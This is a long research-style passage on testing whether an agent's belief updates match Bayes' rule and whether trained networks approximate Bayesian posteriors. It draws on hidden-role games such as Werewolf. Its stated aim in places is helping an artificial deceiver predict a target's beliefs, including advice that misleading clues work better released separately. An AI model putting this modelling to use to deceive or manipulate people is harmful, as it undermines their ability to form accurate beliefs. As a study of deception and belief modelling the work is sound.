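This is a weak requirement, because a rule can pass even when the matching Bayesian has a very inaccurate model of the world. If a speaker can do only two things, any rule that raises the belief after one and lowers it after the other will pass, whatever the amounts. The listener that adds 0.10 for every accusation and ignores silence fails, because its possible new beliefs are 0.40 and 0.30, and its prior of 0.30 is not strictly between them. A Bayesian that learns something from an accusation must also learn something from its absence. But if silence lowered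 this listener's belief to 0.299, it would pass, although the matching Bayesian would expect only 1% of speakers to accuse X, when 38% of them do.

### An observer who grows more suspicious whatever happens

Some update rules fail this check by a wide margin. For example, an observer might start at 0.5 and move to 0.6 or 0.7, depending on which of two signals the speaker sends. No weighted average of 0.6 and 0.7 equals 0.5, so no Bayesian with that prior and a model covering only those two signals could hold these beliefs.

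*Base-rate neglect*, the habit of giving the prior too little weight, can produce such an observer. A listener that ignored the prior of 0.30 and treated both roles as equally likely would go to 0.52 / 0.84 = 0.62 after an accusation and 0.48 / 1.16 = 0.41 after silence. Both are above 0.30, so X looks guiltier in either case. Bohren and Hauser list base-rate neglect among the rules that fail for some parameters and some kinds of evidence. They also point out that the rule passes if the agent's real prior is the distorted one, so this listener would be Bayesian if its prior were 0.5. A modeller should therefore measure the target's prior before calling the target irrational, and not assume that the target has taken into account how many wolves the game contains.

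There is a second way to rescue the always-suspicious observer. Bohren and Hauser allow the wrong model to give positive probability only to signals that can really occur. Molavi, in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, drops this restriction, and with finitely many states and a prior that rules none of them out, almost nothing is left to violate. Suppose the observer expects that innocent players will be cleared half the time, by an alibi or someone else's confession, and that wolves never will be:

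| What the observer expects | If X is a wolf | If X is not a wolf | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The milder signal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The stronger signal | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Proof of innocence | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The three signals have overall probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the weighted average of the three beliefs is 0.15 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.5. If the game has no way of clearing anyone, the third signal never comes, and its absence makes the observer more suspicious every time. This explanation is coherent and might be true of some players, but the beliefs alone give no reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that the observer is biased. We can find out by asking the observer how likely X is to be cleared.

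The check gets stricter when there are more roles than signals. Take three roles and a signal with two outcomes, and let the probabilities of the first outcome under the three roles be a₁, a₂ and a₃, all different. If *log-odds under-reaction*, the slow updating with a fraction β described earlier, applies to every pair of roles, the target in effect raises each likelihood to the power β. For a target with β = 0.5 to match a Bayesian, there would have to be two constants c and d such that

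c√aᵢ + d√(1 − aᵢ) = 1

for all three roles, because each role's two likelihoods must add up to 1. The points (√aᵢ, √(1 − aᵢ)) lie on a circle, and a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. So the constants don't exist, and no Bayesian with that prior and only those two signals matches this target. With two roles the same target always passes. In Rescue the General there are three roles but ten actions, which leaves much more room.

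### The beliefs that an agent expects to have

With two roles and two signals, the update rule determines the matching model completely. With more signals it usually doesn't. Suppose a speaker can accuse X, say nothing or defend X, and that the listener moves from 0.30 to 0.60, 0.30 or 0.10. Two Bayesians who make exactly these updates are:

| | Accuses X | Says nothing | Defends X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
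| New belief that X is a wolf | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability expected by the first listener | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Probability expected by the second listener | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Both sets of expectations average to 0.30. The first listener thinks speakers rarely say anything useful, while the second thinks they usually do. If a player votes against X only when its belief is above 0.5, the first expects a speech to change its vote one time in ten and the second three times in ten, so the second has more reason to call a meeting or question a witness. The two listeners differ on the fifth demand from the earlier list, the target's expectations about its own future beliefs, and no record of updates will show that difference.

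Bohren and Hauser therefore add a second object, the *belief forecast*, which is the agent's own probability distribution over the beliefs it may hold after the next signal. Some Bayesian could make a given forecast if and only if the forecast averages to the prior. Their main theorem covers the rule and the forecast together. The two match a single misspecified Bayesian if and only if the forecast averages to the prior and there are "no unexpected beliefs", meaning that the agent expects to end up at all the beliefs its rule can produce and at no others. The model is then essentially unique, and its likelihoods are

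P(e | role) = P(role | e) × P(e) / P(role),

where P(role | e) comes from the update rule and P(e) from the forecast. "Essentially" covers the case where two signals lead to the same belief. The forecast then fixes only their combined probability, and how the model divides it between them makes no difference to behaviour.

The joint condition can fail even when each part passes. Suppose a signal moves a target's belief from 0.5 to either 0.65 or 0.35, but the target, asked beforehand, predicts that it will end at 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Some Bayesian could make these updates, and some Bayesian could make this forecast, since it averages to the starting belief of 0.5. But no single model accounts for both, because the target never reaches either of the beliefs it expected. This can happen when people know how good a piece of evidence is but don't realise that they will underuse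 it. The condition is easier to meet when signals take many values, because a biased agent may still reach all the same beliefs, only at different frequencies.

Bohren and Hauser's example of a firm choosing a technology shows how much an agent's forecast of its own updates can matter. Each of two technologies is equally likely to be good or bad. Examining one costs the firm 0.1 and gives a noisy signal of its value, and adopting a good one earns 1. The firm thinks the signals are noisier than they are, so it under-reacts to them. Its updates are the same whatever it forecasts, but it examines the second technology too often if it wrongly expects to update correctly in future, and too seldom if it correctly anticipates its under-reaction.

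When agents learn from one another, the forecast can even determine what they end up believing. In another of Bohren and Hauser's applications, agents with confirmation bias sometimes misread evidence against their current view. An agent who learns alone and misreads evidence often enough may become certain of something false, whatever it expected beforehand. But when agents watch each other's choices and treat misread signals as uninformative, the outcome can depend on how many uninformative signals they expect. If they expect almost none (a probability of 0.01), they can again settle on a falsehood. If they expect half of all signals to be uninformative, their beliefs can cycle without ever settling. In multi-agent research, two simulated Werewolf villages with the same update rule could therefore have very different discussions because their forecasts differ.

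### Linear under-reaction, and what happens at another prior

The most common model of a cautious target is *linear under-reaction*, in which the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the correct Bayesian belief, with weight λ below 1 on the Bayesian belief. If the prior is 0.5 and a signal points to the truth with probability 0.8, a correct Bayesian moves to 0.8 or 0.2. A target with λ = 0.5 moves to 0.65 or 0.35, as would a Bayesian who thought the signal's accuracy was 0.65.

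Bohren and Hauser give a formula for the matching model at any prior, on the assumption that the target correctly anticipates its own beliefs. The likelihood that the target uses is

λ × (true likelihood) + (1 − λ) × (overall probability of the signal).

The target updates as if it believed that a fraction 1 − λ of signals were noise, with each signal appearing as often as it does among real signals but independently of the truth. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

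The model changes when the prior is 0.9. A favourable signal has an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the target's likelihoods for it become 0.77 if the hypothesis is true and 0.47 if it is false. Their ratio is 1.64, compared with 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 before. An unfavourable signal multiplies the odds by 0.43, compared with 0.54 before. The noise would have to depend on the target's current belief, and it is hard to think of a real source of evidence whose noise does this.

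A second, stricter check is whether one fixed model fits the updates at every prior. Bohren and Hauser prove that an update rule which passes the first check at every prior also passes this one if and only if the ratio of the odds after a signal to the odds before it doesn't depend on the prior. Linear under-reaction fails. Log-odds under-reaction passes when there are two roles, because it always multiplies the odds by the same power of the true likelihood ratio. The credulous listener also passes, because its odds go up by a factor of 3.5 after every accusation. To run the check, a modeller gives the target the same evidence at two or three starting beliefs, which is easy when the target is a language model and can be arranged in a game by varying what happened earlier.

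### Evidence in one piece or several

Sequences are harder to fit, because the target's belief after one signal is the starting point for the next. Suppose the linear target with λ = 0.5 receives two signals of accuracy 0.8 that agree. If it processes them together, the Bayesian belief is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, and averaging that with the prior of 0.5 gives 0.72. If it processes them one at a time, its belief first moves to 0.65. The Bayesian belief starting from there is 0.88, and the average of 0.65 and 0.88 is 0.77. A Bayesian who uses one model throughout, right or wrong, can't reach different final beliefs from the same evidence unless it treats the way the evidence was presented as informative.

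*Divisible Updating* (Cripps, 2018) illustrates the problem using the example of people waiting for a bus. Each minute without a bus is evidence that the service is bad. Someone who has waited at the stop and updated every minute ends up with a different belief from someone who has just arrived and learns how long it has been since a bus came, even if both began with the same prior and use the same linear rule. If they under-react to evidence, the new arrival is more optimistic after two minutes without a bus. This is because the new arrival averages with the original prior, while the person who has been waiting makes the second update by averaging with a belief that the first update already made more pessimistic.

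Cripps calls an update rule *divisible* if the final belief doesn't depend on how the agent splits up its evidence, and shows that this is equivalent to the final belief not depending on the order in which the evidence arrives. The main result characterises all such rules, given three milder conditions: uninformative evidence changes nothing, the names of the signals don't matter, and the rule is continuous and can reach any belief in exactly one way. Every divisible rule then works in three steps:

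1. Transform the current belief into a "shadow" belief by some fixed, continuous and reversible mapping F.
2. Update the shadow belief by Bayes' rule with the true likelihoods.
3. Transform the result back.

Log-odds under-reaction is an example. F divides the log odds by β, Bayes' rule adds the full log likelihood ratio, and the reverse step multiplies the sum by β. The result is the old log odds plus β times the log likelihood ratio. With β = 0.5 and a prior of 0.5, a signal of accuracy 0.8 moves the shadow belief to 0.8 and the actual belief to 0.67.

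Cripps also proves that if a divisible rule has the martingale property under the true likelihoods, then F must leave every belief unchanged and the rule is Bayes' rule. A non-Bayesian rule must therefore lack at least one of these properties. Linear under-reaction lacks only divisibility, and log-odds under-reaction lacks only the martingale property. The log-odds violation can be small: with β = 0.5, the listener's average belief in the accusation example would fall only from 0.300 to 0.298 after one speaker. A modeller would need a very large sample to detect this change, but a much smaller one should reveal the gap between 0.72 and 0.77.

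Beliefs updated by a divisible rule also converge to the truth, as they do under Bayes' rule, if the rule leaves certain beliefs unchanged and the evidence is informative. Before then, however, they can move away from the truth on average. Suppose an over-reacting target with β = 2 gives the truth a probability of 0.9. A signal of accuracy 0.8 moves that belief to 0.99 if it supports the truth and to 0.36 if it opposes it, so the average belief falls to 0.87. A researcher who saw well-informed players become less sure of the truth on average might suspect a deceiver even though nobody had lied to the players.

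People's belief updating does not seem to be divisible. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) cites evidence that people who see observations one after another end up with different beliefs than if they had seen them all at once, and notes that the linear rule can accommodate this. The way a deception study presents evidence therefore matters, and a player who reads each message as it arrives may need a different model from one who reads the whole transcript before voting. A deceiver facing a player who under-reacts according to the linear rule would also do better to release two misleading clues separately than together.

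### When the modeller sees only actions

Everything so far assumes that the modeller can observe beliefs. Often the modeller sees only actions, such as votes, shots and bets, which makes it even harder to reject the Bayesian model. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, ask when a sequence of actions could have come from some Bayesian whose goals are known but whose information is not. In one of their examples, a chief executive can invest 1 in a project and later either pull out or invest another 1. The project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing otherwise. An executive who invests and then pulls out loses 1 whatever the conditions, so never investing would have been better in every case. But the behaviour is rational if the executive received good news before investing and bad news afterwards.

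A sequence is ruled out only if a single plan of deviation would have improved on it whatever the agent had learned, without making the agent worse off elsewhere. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies now, for a payoff of 5 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong, or wait and receive a fraction δ of these amounts. Choosing by coin toss now gives an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right. Waiting earns at most 5δ, so no information could justify waiting if δ is below 0.8.

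Data from a whole population allow a stricter test. In the investment example, at most two thirds of executives can rationally invest and then pull out. If a fraction q does so, they lose 1 each, and the remaining 1 − q gain at most 2 each. Staying out would give every executive zero, so the average payoff from investing must be at least zero, which means 2(1 − q) − q ≥ 0 and q ≤ 2/3. This bound assumes that the executives understand their information correctly. Misspecified Bayesians who always overrated the first piece of news could all invest and all pull out, so a fraction above two thirds rules out only correctly specified Bayesians.

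Hidden-role games can also break De Oliveira and Lamba's assumption that the agent's information doesn't depend on its actions, for example when a blue player follows a suspect. They report that later work extends the result for single sequences to such cases, but the population results remain open.

### What a match proves

The usual defence of as-if models in economics goes back to Milton Friedman, who argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiards player doesn't solve equations, but we can predict his shots by supposing that he does. Defenders of Bayesian models in psychology similarly argue that the model describes which beliefs the evidence supports and leaves open how a mind arrives at them. This position is attractive to someone building an artificial deceiver, because the deceiver needs to know what the target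 will believe but not how the target comes to believe it.

Critics reply that the Bayesian model makes no predictions until someone chooses a prior and likelihoods, and that choosing both freely lets it fit nearly anything. The results above largely support this for single updates. The problem is worse when the evidence consists of statements rather than events with known probabilities. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, consider an agent who hears a statement such as "A is at least twice as likely as B". To update on it, a Bayesian needs the probability that somebody would say exactly this under each hypothesis. If the modeller can choose those probabilities freely, essentially any update rule counts as Bayesian. Most of the evidence in a game of Werewolf is of this kind.

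A second objection is that a match with one Bayesian doesn't rule out other descriptions. The target that moves from 0.5 to 0.67 after a signal of accuracy 0.8 may be a Bayesian who thinks the accuracy is two thirds. It may also know the accuracy and discount the evidence, or hold the correct Bayesian belief of 0.8 internally and report a more cautious one, as in Cripps's three steps. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) adds that a behavioural economist would classify this kind of discounting as an error, while a statistician may recommend it as protection against a wrong model. The same ambiguity affects whole populations. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, point out that researchers usually explain disagreement by supposing that everyone is Bayesian and has different information. Differences in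 how people update can also explain it, and researchers who don't know what each person has seen can't use the data to tell the two explanations apart.

The critics are right that a match found after the fact proves very little. But this doesn't refute Friedman's argument, which only requires the model to predict. The modeller has to run a test that the model could fail, by setting the misspecified likelihoods using some of the data, holding them constant, and predicting cases that weren't used to set them.

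Here is what happens to the linear target with λ = 0.5. The modeller sees it move from 0.5 to 0.65, concludes that it is a Bayesian who thinks the accuracy is 0.65, and makes predictions for other cases with the same kind of signal:

| Case | Prediction | Target's actual belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior 0.5, one favourable signal (used for fitting) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Prior 0.9, one favourable signal | 0.94 | 0.94 |
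| Prior 0.9, one unfavourable signal | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Prior 0.5, two favourable signals, one at a time | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Prior 0.5, two favourable signals together | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Prior 0.5, ten favourable signals, one at a time | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Prior 0.5, ten favourable signals together | 0.998 | 0.75 |

Although the target isn't Bayesian, the Bayesian model is still very good for evidence that arrives piece by piece, and its largest error in those rows is about 0.03. It is useless for evidence that arrives in a block, because the linear target can never move more than halfway from its prior to certainty in one step. A modeller who tested only piece-by-piece evidence would miss this failure.

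The new cases have to be ones on which the rival descriptions disagree. A target with log-odds under-reaction and β = 0.45 also moves from 0.5 to 0.65, and after that it agrees with the fitted Bayesian in every row of the table. Their predictions differ if the signal's accuracy rises to 0.95 and the target knows it: the linear target moves to 0.73, the log-odds target moves to 0.79, and a Bayesian convinced that all such signals have an accuracy of 0.65 still moves to 0.65. To catch a target that understates its beliefs, the modeller can offer it bets, since a target that really holds 0.8 should accept odds that one at 0.67 would refuse.

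How a credulous listener reacts to an exposed lie shows whether the Bayesian model fits. If the listener really is a Bayesian with no concept of a liar, learning that an accused player was innocent won't change how it treats the accuser, because honest speakers accuse innocent players 20% of the time. It will believe the next accusation just as readily. Most people would become wary. A modeller who had fitted the credulous model only to first accusations would keep predicting trust, and a deceiver relying on that model would keep lying to someone who had stopped believing the accusations.

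## Ask whether training pushes the target towards Bayes' rule

The checks so far can show that a Bayesian description of a target is possible, but they give no reason to expect it to be accurate. Training gives a reason if the target is a network with a role predictor. If the network learns from the true roles in enough games, its best possible output is the Bayesian posterior for the opponents it met in training. How close a real network comes to that posterior depends on several conditions, most of which a modeller can check before measuring any beliefs.

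### Why log loss favours the posterior

Suppose a role predictor is trained on many games of the accusation example. After the speaker's turn, it outputs a probability q that X is a wolf. The training procedure then uses X's actual role to compute the *log loss*, which is the log score with its sign reversed. The loss is −ln q if X is a wolf and −ln(1 − q) if not. Aitchison and colleagues trained the role predictor in Rescue the General this way.

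Take all the training games with the same history h, and let p be the fraction of them in which X is a wolf. The average loss on those games is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Its derivative, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the loss is lowest. With enough games, p approaches P(wolf | h), which is what Bayes' rule calculates from the prior and the likelihoods. In 1,000 games of the example, about 380 contain an accusation, and X is a wolf in about 156 of those. The best output after an accusation is therefore 156/380 ≈ 0.41, which matches the Bayesian answer even though the predictor isn't given the frequency of liars.

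*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* proves the general version, for any number of possible answers and any kind of network. The theorem identifies the best output, but it doesn't guarantee that a given network can produce it or that training will find it.

The strength of the push also varies. When the predictor outputs q instead of p, it pays an extra loss equal to the relative entropy, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. For four of the listeners met so far, the average extra loss per game is:

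| Listener | Belief after an accusation | Belief after silence | Extra loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct Bayesian | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Log-odds under-reaction, β = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| Ignores the speaker | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| Trusts every speaker | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.047 |

Training against these speakers should remove credulity fairly quickly, because credulity adds a lot to the loss. Correcting under-reaction reduces the loss much less. A listener that moves its belief only half as far as it should already gets three quarters of the improvement that the speaker's behaviour makes possible. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same extra loss to measure a network's departures from Bayes' rule, instead of treating each one as a refutation of the Bayesian model.

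### Learning the answers without the rule

A correct Bayesian computes each posterior when the evidence arrives, but a trained network has done most of the computation beforehand, by adjusting its weights until they map histories directly to good answers. Statisticians call this *amortised inference*, because the computation used in training is spread over every later use. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that learns from synthetic data and can then process millions of new batches quickly, whereas most older methods solve a new optimisation problem for each one.

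With a single speaker, the network could memorise two numbers. Ten speakers produce 1,024 possible histories and thirty produce over a billion, so the network has to generalise from the histories in its training data to similar ones. How it generalises depends on its architecture, as in the small transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues analysed.

The loss also weights each history by how often it occurs. All ten speakers accuse X in only about one game in 2,300, so a bad answer in those games adds almost nothing to the training loss. We should therefore expect a network to be closest to Bayesian on common histories.

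### What has to go right in training

The argument needs five conditions, and each of them rules out a different failure.

- *Enough capacity and data.* A network that is too small gives the same answer to histories that call for different beliefs, and one with too little data may memorise accidents of its training games. In the problem that Cannella and colleagues study, the amount of training data their proof requires grows faster than any power of the sequence length, although less may be enough in practice.
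- *Enough memory of the history.* A network that has lost an early accusation can at best give the posterior for what it still remembers. The role predictor in Rescue the General has a recurrent memory, but it learned from windows of only eight steps, which gave it little direct training in linking an action to much earlier events.
- *Training to convergence.* If training stops early, the network may have learned to read the obvious evidence and still be ignoring the rest.
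- *Opponents that stay as they were.* When the opponents are learning too, the role predictor fits a blend of their recent strategies and lags behind the current one.
- *Test histories like the training ones.* The loss never penalised the network's answers to histories that didn't occur, so those answers could be anything.

### When the share of liars changes

Suppose a predictor learns perfectly from a population with 30% liars, and the share of liars then rises to 60% while the predictor's weights stay fixed. An accusation against X now has probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34 if X is a wolf and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44 if X is not, so it has become evidence that X is innocent.

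| | Predictor trained with 30% liars | Correct posterior with 60% liars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After an accusation | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| After silence | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Starting from a prior of 0.30, the predictor updates in the wrong direction whatever the speaker does. Its expected log score is −0.646, worse than the −0.611 it would get by ignoring speakers. Checking the martingale property would hardly reveal the problem, since the average updated belief is 0.305, close to the prior.

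This predictor is a misspecified Bayesian that still uses the likelihoods from training. A modeller who used likelihoods measured accurately in the current population would get even the direction of each update wrong. For modelling a trained target, knowing its training opponents is therefore more useful than knowing its current ones.

The predictor's output wouldn't show the change either. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) discusses *meta-training*, in which agents train on many related tasks so that they can adapt within each new one. Ordinary meta-training ideally produces a Bayes-optimal agent, which acts in unfamiliar situations as if the uncertainty were known. People often become more cautious when they realise that they don't know the odds, but an agent needs different training to do the same.

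A more varied training population would help. Suppose half of the training games had 30% liars and half had 60%, and players' roles were sometimes revealed. The best predictor would then have to infer the share of liars as well as X's role. After five speakers had each accused a different player who turned out to be innocent, it would assign a probability of 0.83 to the game having 60% liars, and a sixth speaker's accusation of X would lower its belief from 0.30 to 0.27. This learned distrust would still be correct Bayesian updating for the training games.

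Cannella and colleagues prove that training on such variety can produce an estimator that adapts to an unknown distribution. In their problem, each of n items has a hidden rate drawn from an unknown distribution, and the observer sees one random count per item. They generate training distributions at random. The Bayesian estimator for that random mixture is nearly as accurate, on any distribution within a known range, as an estimator given the distribution in advance, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The estimator can adapt because the observations carry information about the distribution behind them. One accusation carries very little information about the share of liars, so a target in a short game has much less opportunity to adapt.

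### Agents trained only for reward

The log-loss argument doesn't cover an agent that learns only from its score in the game. In principle, the posterior over the hidden state contains everything such an agent needs from the history. But as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, calculating it exactly takes too much computation in practice, so the agent learns to compress the history into a vector of numbers useful for choosing actions. Its training doesn't specify what those numbers should mean.

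The vector can leave out anything that doesn't affect the agent's actions. Suppose a player must vote immediately after one speaker and should vote against X only if the probability that X is a wolf is above 0.5. The right vote is the same at 0.41 and at 0.23, so reward alone doesn't train the player to distinguish them. If more speakers will follow, the difference matters because it affects whether later accusations will raise the probability above 0.5.

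Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, observed this kind of selection. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action in mazes and a hillside navigation task, and separately calculated or approximated the exact beliefs. During training, the networks' internal states came to share more information with the beliefs about task-relevant variables and less with the beliefs about irrelevant ones. Networks whose states shared more information with the relevant beliefs also earned more reward.

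This is good evidence that reward can produce something like a belief. But the measure was mutual information, which stays the same under any reversible distortion. A network that stored 0.35 wherever the posterior was 0.41, and distorted every other belief just as consistently, would score just as well. So the result doesn't show that the updates were the right size.

The distinction matters for Rescue the General because the role predictor and the part of the network that chose actions had separate weights, and Aitchison and colleagues discarded the role predictor after training. Log loss pushed the role predictions towards the posterior, while only reward shaped the blue players' decisions to shoot. Building an explicit belief into the agent would connect its predictions to its decisions. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes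 that this can waste effort on irrelevant information, but an explicit belief also lets a designer use it directly, for instance by penalising the agent when a dangerous state becomes too likely.

### How close trained networks come

Trained networks can come very close to exact Bayesian inference in small tasks where the exact answer is known. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. In a typical prediction task, the network watched 20 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicted each flip. In the gambling tasks, it chose repeatedly between two levers with unknown payoffs and learned only from reward. Over ten training runs per task, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact Bayesian solution.

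The networks' internal states matched those of a Bayesian observer less closely than their behaviour did. A Bayesian observer of coin flips needs only the numbers of heads and tails, but Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks may represent heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently. They also tried networks that saw only a window of recent observations. Performance was much worse with short windows, and extending the window to the whole episode almost restored it in some tasks but not in others.

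The hidden quantity in these tasks stayed fixed during an episode, but Shai and colleagues used hidden states that change. One of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. An ideal observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. A transformer that tracked only the next symbol could merge those states, but theirs kept them apart because the differences matter for predicting later symbols. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. In a second process, the match improved gradually over training and disappeared when Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief went with which history. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) treats this arrangement of beliefs as a general result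 of training networks to predict the next symbol.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* compares the outputs of several architectures. In its elimination task, each of 20 inputs has a different secret output, so every revealed pair rules out one possibility for the rest. In the tracking task, the network must follow a hidden state that moves among five values, using probabilities supplied at the start of each sequence. The errors below are average differences in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, between the network's answer and the exact one. The last column gives accuracy at recalling which of several earlier items was paired with a given cue.

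| Network | Elimination, error in bits | Tracking, error in bits | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba, a newer recurrent design | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Matching entropy is a weak test, because a listener that answered 0.59 instead of 0.41 would still pass. But for the transformers, the full distributions also agreed closely, with a relative entropy of about 0.0001 in the tracking task.

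The LSTM's results are the most relevant here because the role predictor in Rescue the General is an LSTM. The LSTM was excellent at accumulating evidence about a fixed fact, which agrees with Mikulik and colleagues' results for the same design, but it was no better than a feedforward network at tracking a changing one. This is fairly reassuring for predicting a player's role, which is fixed. But interpreting a player's actions also depends on what the player has just seen, which changes all the time. The tracking task may exaggerate the difficulty, because its probabilities were new in every sequence, while the rules of a game stay the same.

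Even good networks become less accurate on histories longer than those they trained on. A transformer tuned for the tracking task had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, its training length. Its error rose to 0.013 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50, which is still small. A variant without attention in its last two layers looked nearly as good at 20 observations, with an error of 0.0016 bits, but its error rose to 0.56 bits at 30 and 1.79 at 50. Testing both networks only at the training length would have given little warning of this difference.

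Cannella and colleagues found a case in which the error on long histories has a simple form. Their transformer has no information about the order of its inputs, and its attention layers take averages, so its output depends on the proportions of different observations, not their number. If such a network learned the accusation example from games with ten speakers, it would correctly output 0.82 when seven of them accused X. It would also output 0.82 when 14 out of 20 accused X, although the correct posterior is 0.98. In general, a network trained on n observations and given a larger number m raises the likelihoods to the power n/m. With two roles, this is log-odds under-reaction with β = n/m. In experiments with several training and test lengths, the power that best fitted the trained transformers was close to n/m. A modeller could therefore predict this β from the training length alone.

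Most transformers do receive information about order, and this causes a different error. Chlon and colleagues report that transformers often change their predictions when the same examples arrive in another order, even if the order carries no information. They trace this to the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each symbol's position. The predictions were still closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a simple rule that fits the observed frequencies and ignores the prior.

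The variety of the training tasks also matters. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover a network's implied beliefs by letting it continue a sequence many times and calculating the hidden quantity from each continuation. After 5 ones in 32 binary symbols, for example, the spread of results closely matched the exact posterior for the frequency of ones. They then trained networks on a limited number of tasks and compared them with two Bayesians. One has a prior that contains only the training tasks, so in a game it would treat every new opponent as one it had met in training. The other has a prior that covers the whole range from which the training tasks came.

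With eight training tasks, the networks behaved like the first Bayesian on familiar data. As the number of tasks rose, they moved towards the second, even though the first minimises the training loss. At intermediate numbers of tasks, a network resembled the second Bayesian early in training and the first later on. Longer training can therefore bring a target closer to the correct posterior for the opponents it trained against while making it worse at judging new ones. A modeller who doesn't know how varied the training was can't be sure which prior to use.

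On unfamiliar data, networks that had learned to predict draws from an urn still matched the first Bayesian. But in a regression task, where the network had to infer a linear relationship from eight examples, its implied beliefs matched neither Bayesian. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the network departed from both or their method of recovering its beliefs failed. Either way, a low training loss does little to help a modeller predict beliefs on unfamiliar histories, which a deceiver may choose on purpose.

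## Measure how far the updates are from Bayes' rule

A modeller has reason to expect roughly Bayesian beliefs from some targets because of how they were trained, but must measure their updates to find out how large the remaining errors are. Some tests require the likelihood of every observation, while others need only a record of the target's beliefs.

### Regress the new belief on the old belief and the evidence

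The most informative test goes back to experiments that the economist David Grether published in 1980. The modeller needs the likelihoods and the target's beliefs before and after each observation, and fits the equation

new log odds = α + γ × old log odds + β × log likelihood ratio + error.

Under Bayes' rule, α is 0 and both γ and β are 1. In odds form, γ is the exponent on the prior odds and β is the exponent on the likelihood ratio. A β below 1 is log-odds under-reaction, and a γ below 1 is base-rate neglect. A positive α means the target leans towards suspicion whatever it observes.

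The starting beliefs have to vary. If every trial begins at 0.30, the old log odds are always −0.85, and the regression can't separate γ from α.

The regression also produces exponents for targets that don't follow a rule of this form. For example, fitting the linear target with λ = 0.5 at priors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with signals of accuracy 0.8, gives γ = 0.92 and β = 0.47. This looks like under-reaction with a little base-rate neglect, although the linear rule stays closer to the prior than Bayes' rule does. The poor fit is visible in the pattern of errors. From a prior of 0.9, a favourable signal moves this target's log odds 36% of the Bayesian distance and an unfavourable one moves them 60%, so no single β describes the target.

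Measurement noise causes similar mistakes. Random error in the measured old beliefs tends to lower γ, and random error in the likelihoods tends to lower β. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can therefore seem to have both biases when these measurements are noisy.

Benjamin (2018) reviewed the experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* and found that people generally under-react to new information but also neglect base rates. Under-reaction keeps a belief near the prior, while base-rate neglect pulls it away. Benjamin conjectures that under-reaction dominates when the prior is near 0.5 and base-rate neglect dominates when it is near 0 or 1. This fits the equation, because the old log odds are zero at a prior of 0.5, so γ has no effect there.

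But a single β is unlikely to describe a person's response to all evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people over-react to weak signals and under-react to strong ones. Earlier studies that found under-reaction mostly used signals with an accuracy above 60%. The accusation in our example is about as informative as a signal with 62% accuracy, near the bottom of that range. A modeller who took β from a typical laboratory study could therefore predict under-reaction to an accusation when real listeners over-react to it.

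### Wrong likelihoods look like biased updating

The regression compares the target with a Bayesian who holds the modeller's likelihoods, so wrong likelihoods can make a Bayesian target look biased.

The credulous listener treats every speaker as honest, so an accusation adds 1.25 to its log odds and silence subtracts 0.98. The true log likelihood ratios are 0.49 for an accusation and −0.35 for silence. A modeller who uses these true ratios finds β = 2.7 and concludes that the listener over-reacts, but β is exactly 1 if the modeller uses the listener's own likelihoods.

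Modellers can also make the opposite mistake. A modeller who ignores the possibility of lying and tests a correct Bayesian finds β = 0.37, which looks like severe under-reaction. This risk is serious in deception research because the likelihood of a statement depends on how often people lie, which modellers rarely know.

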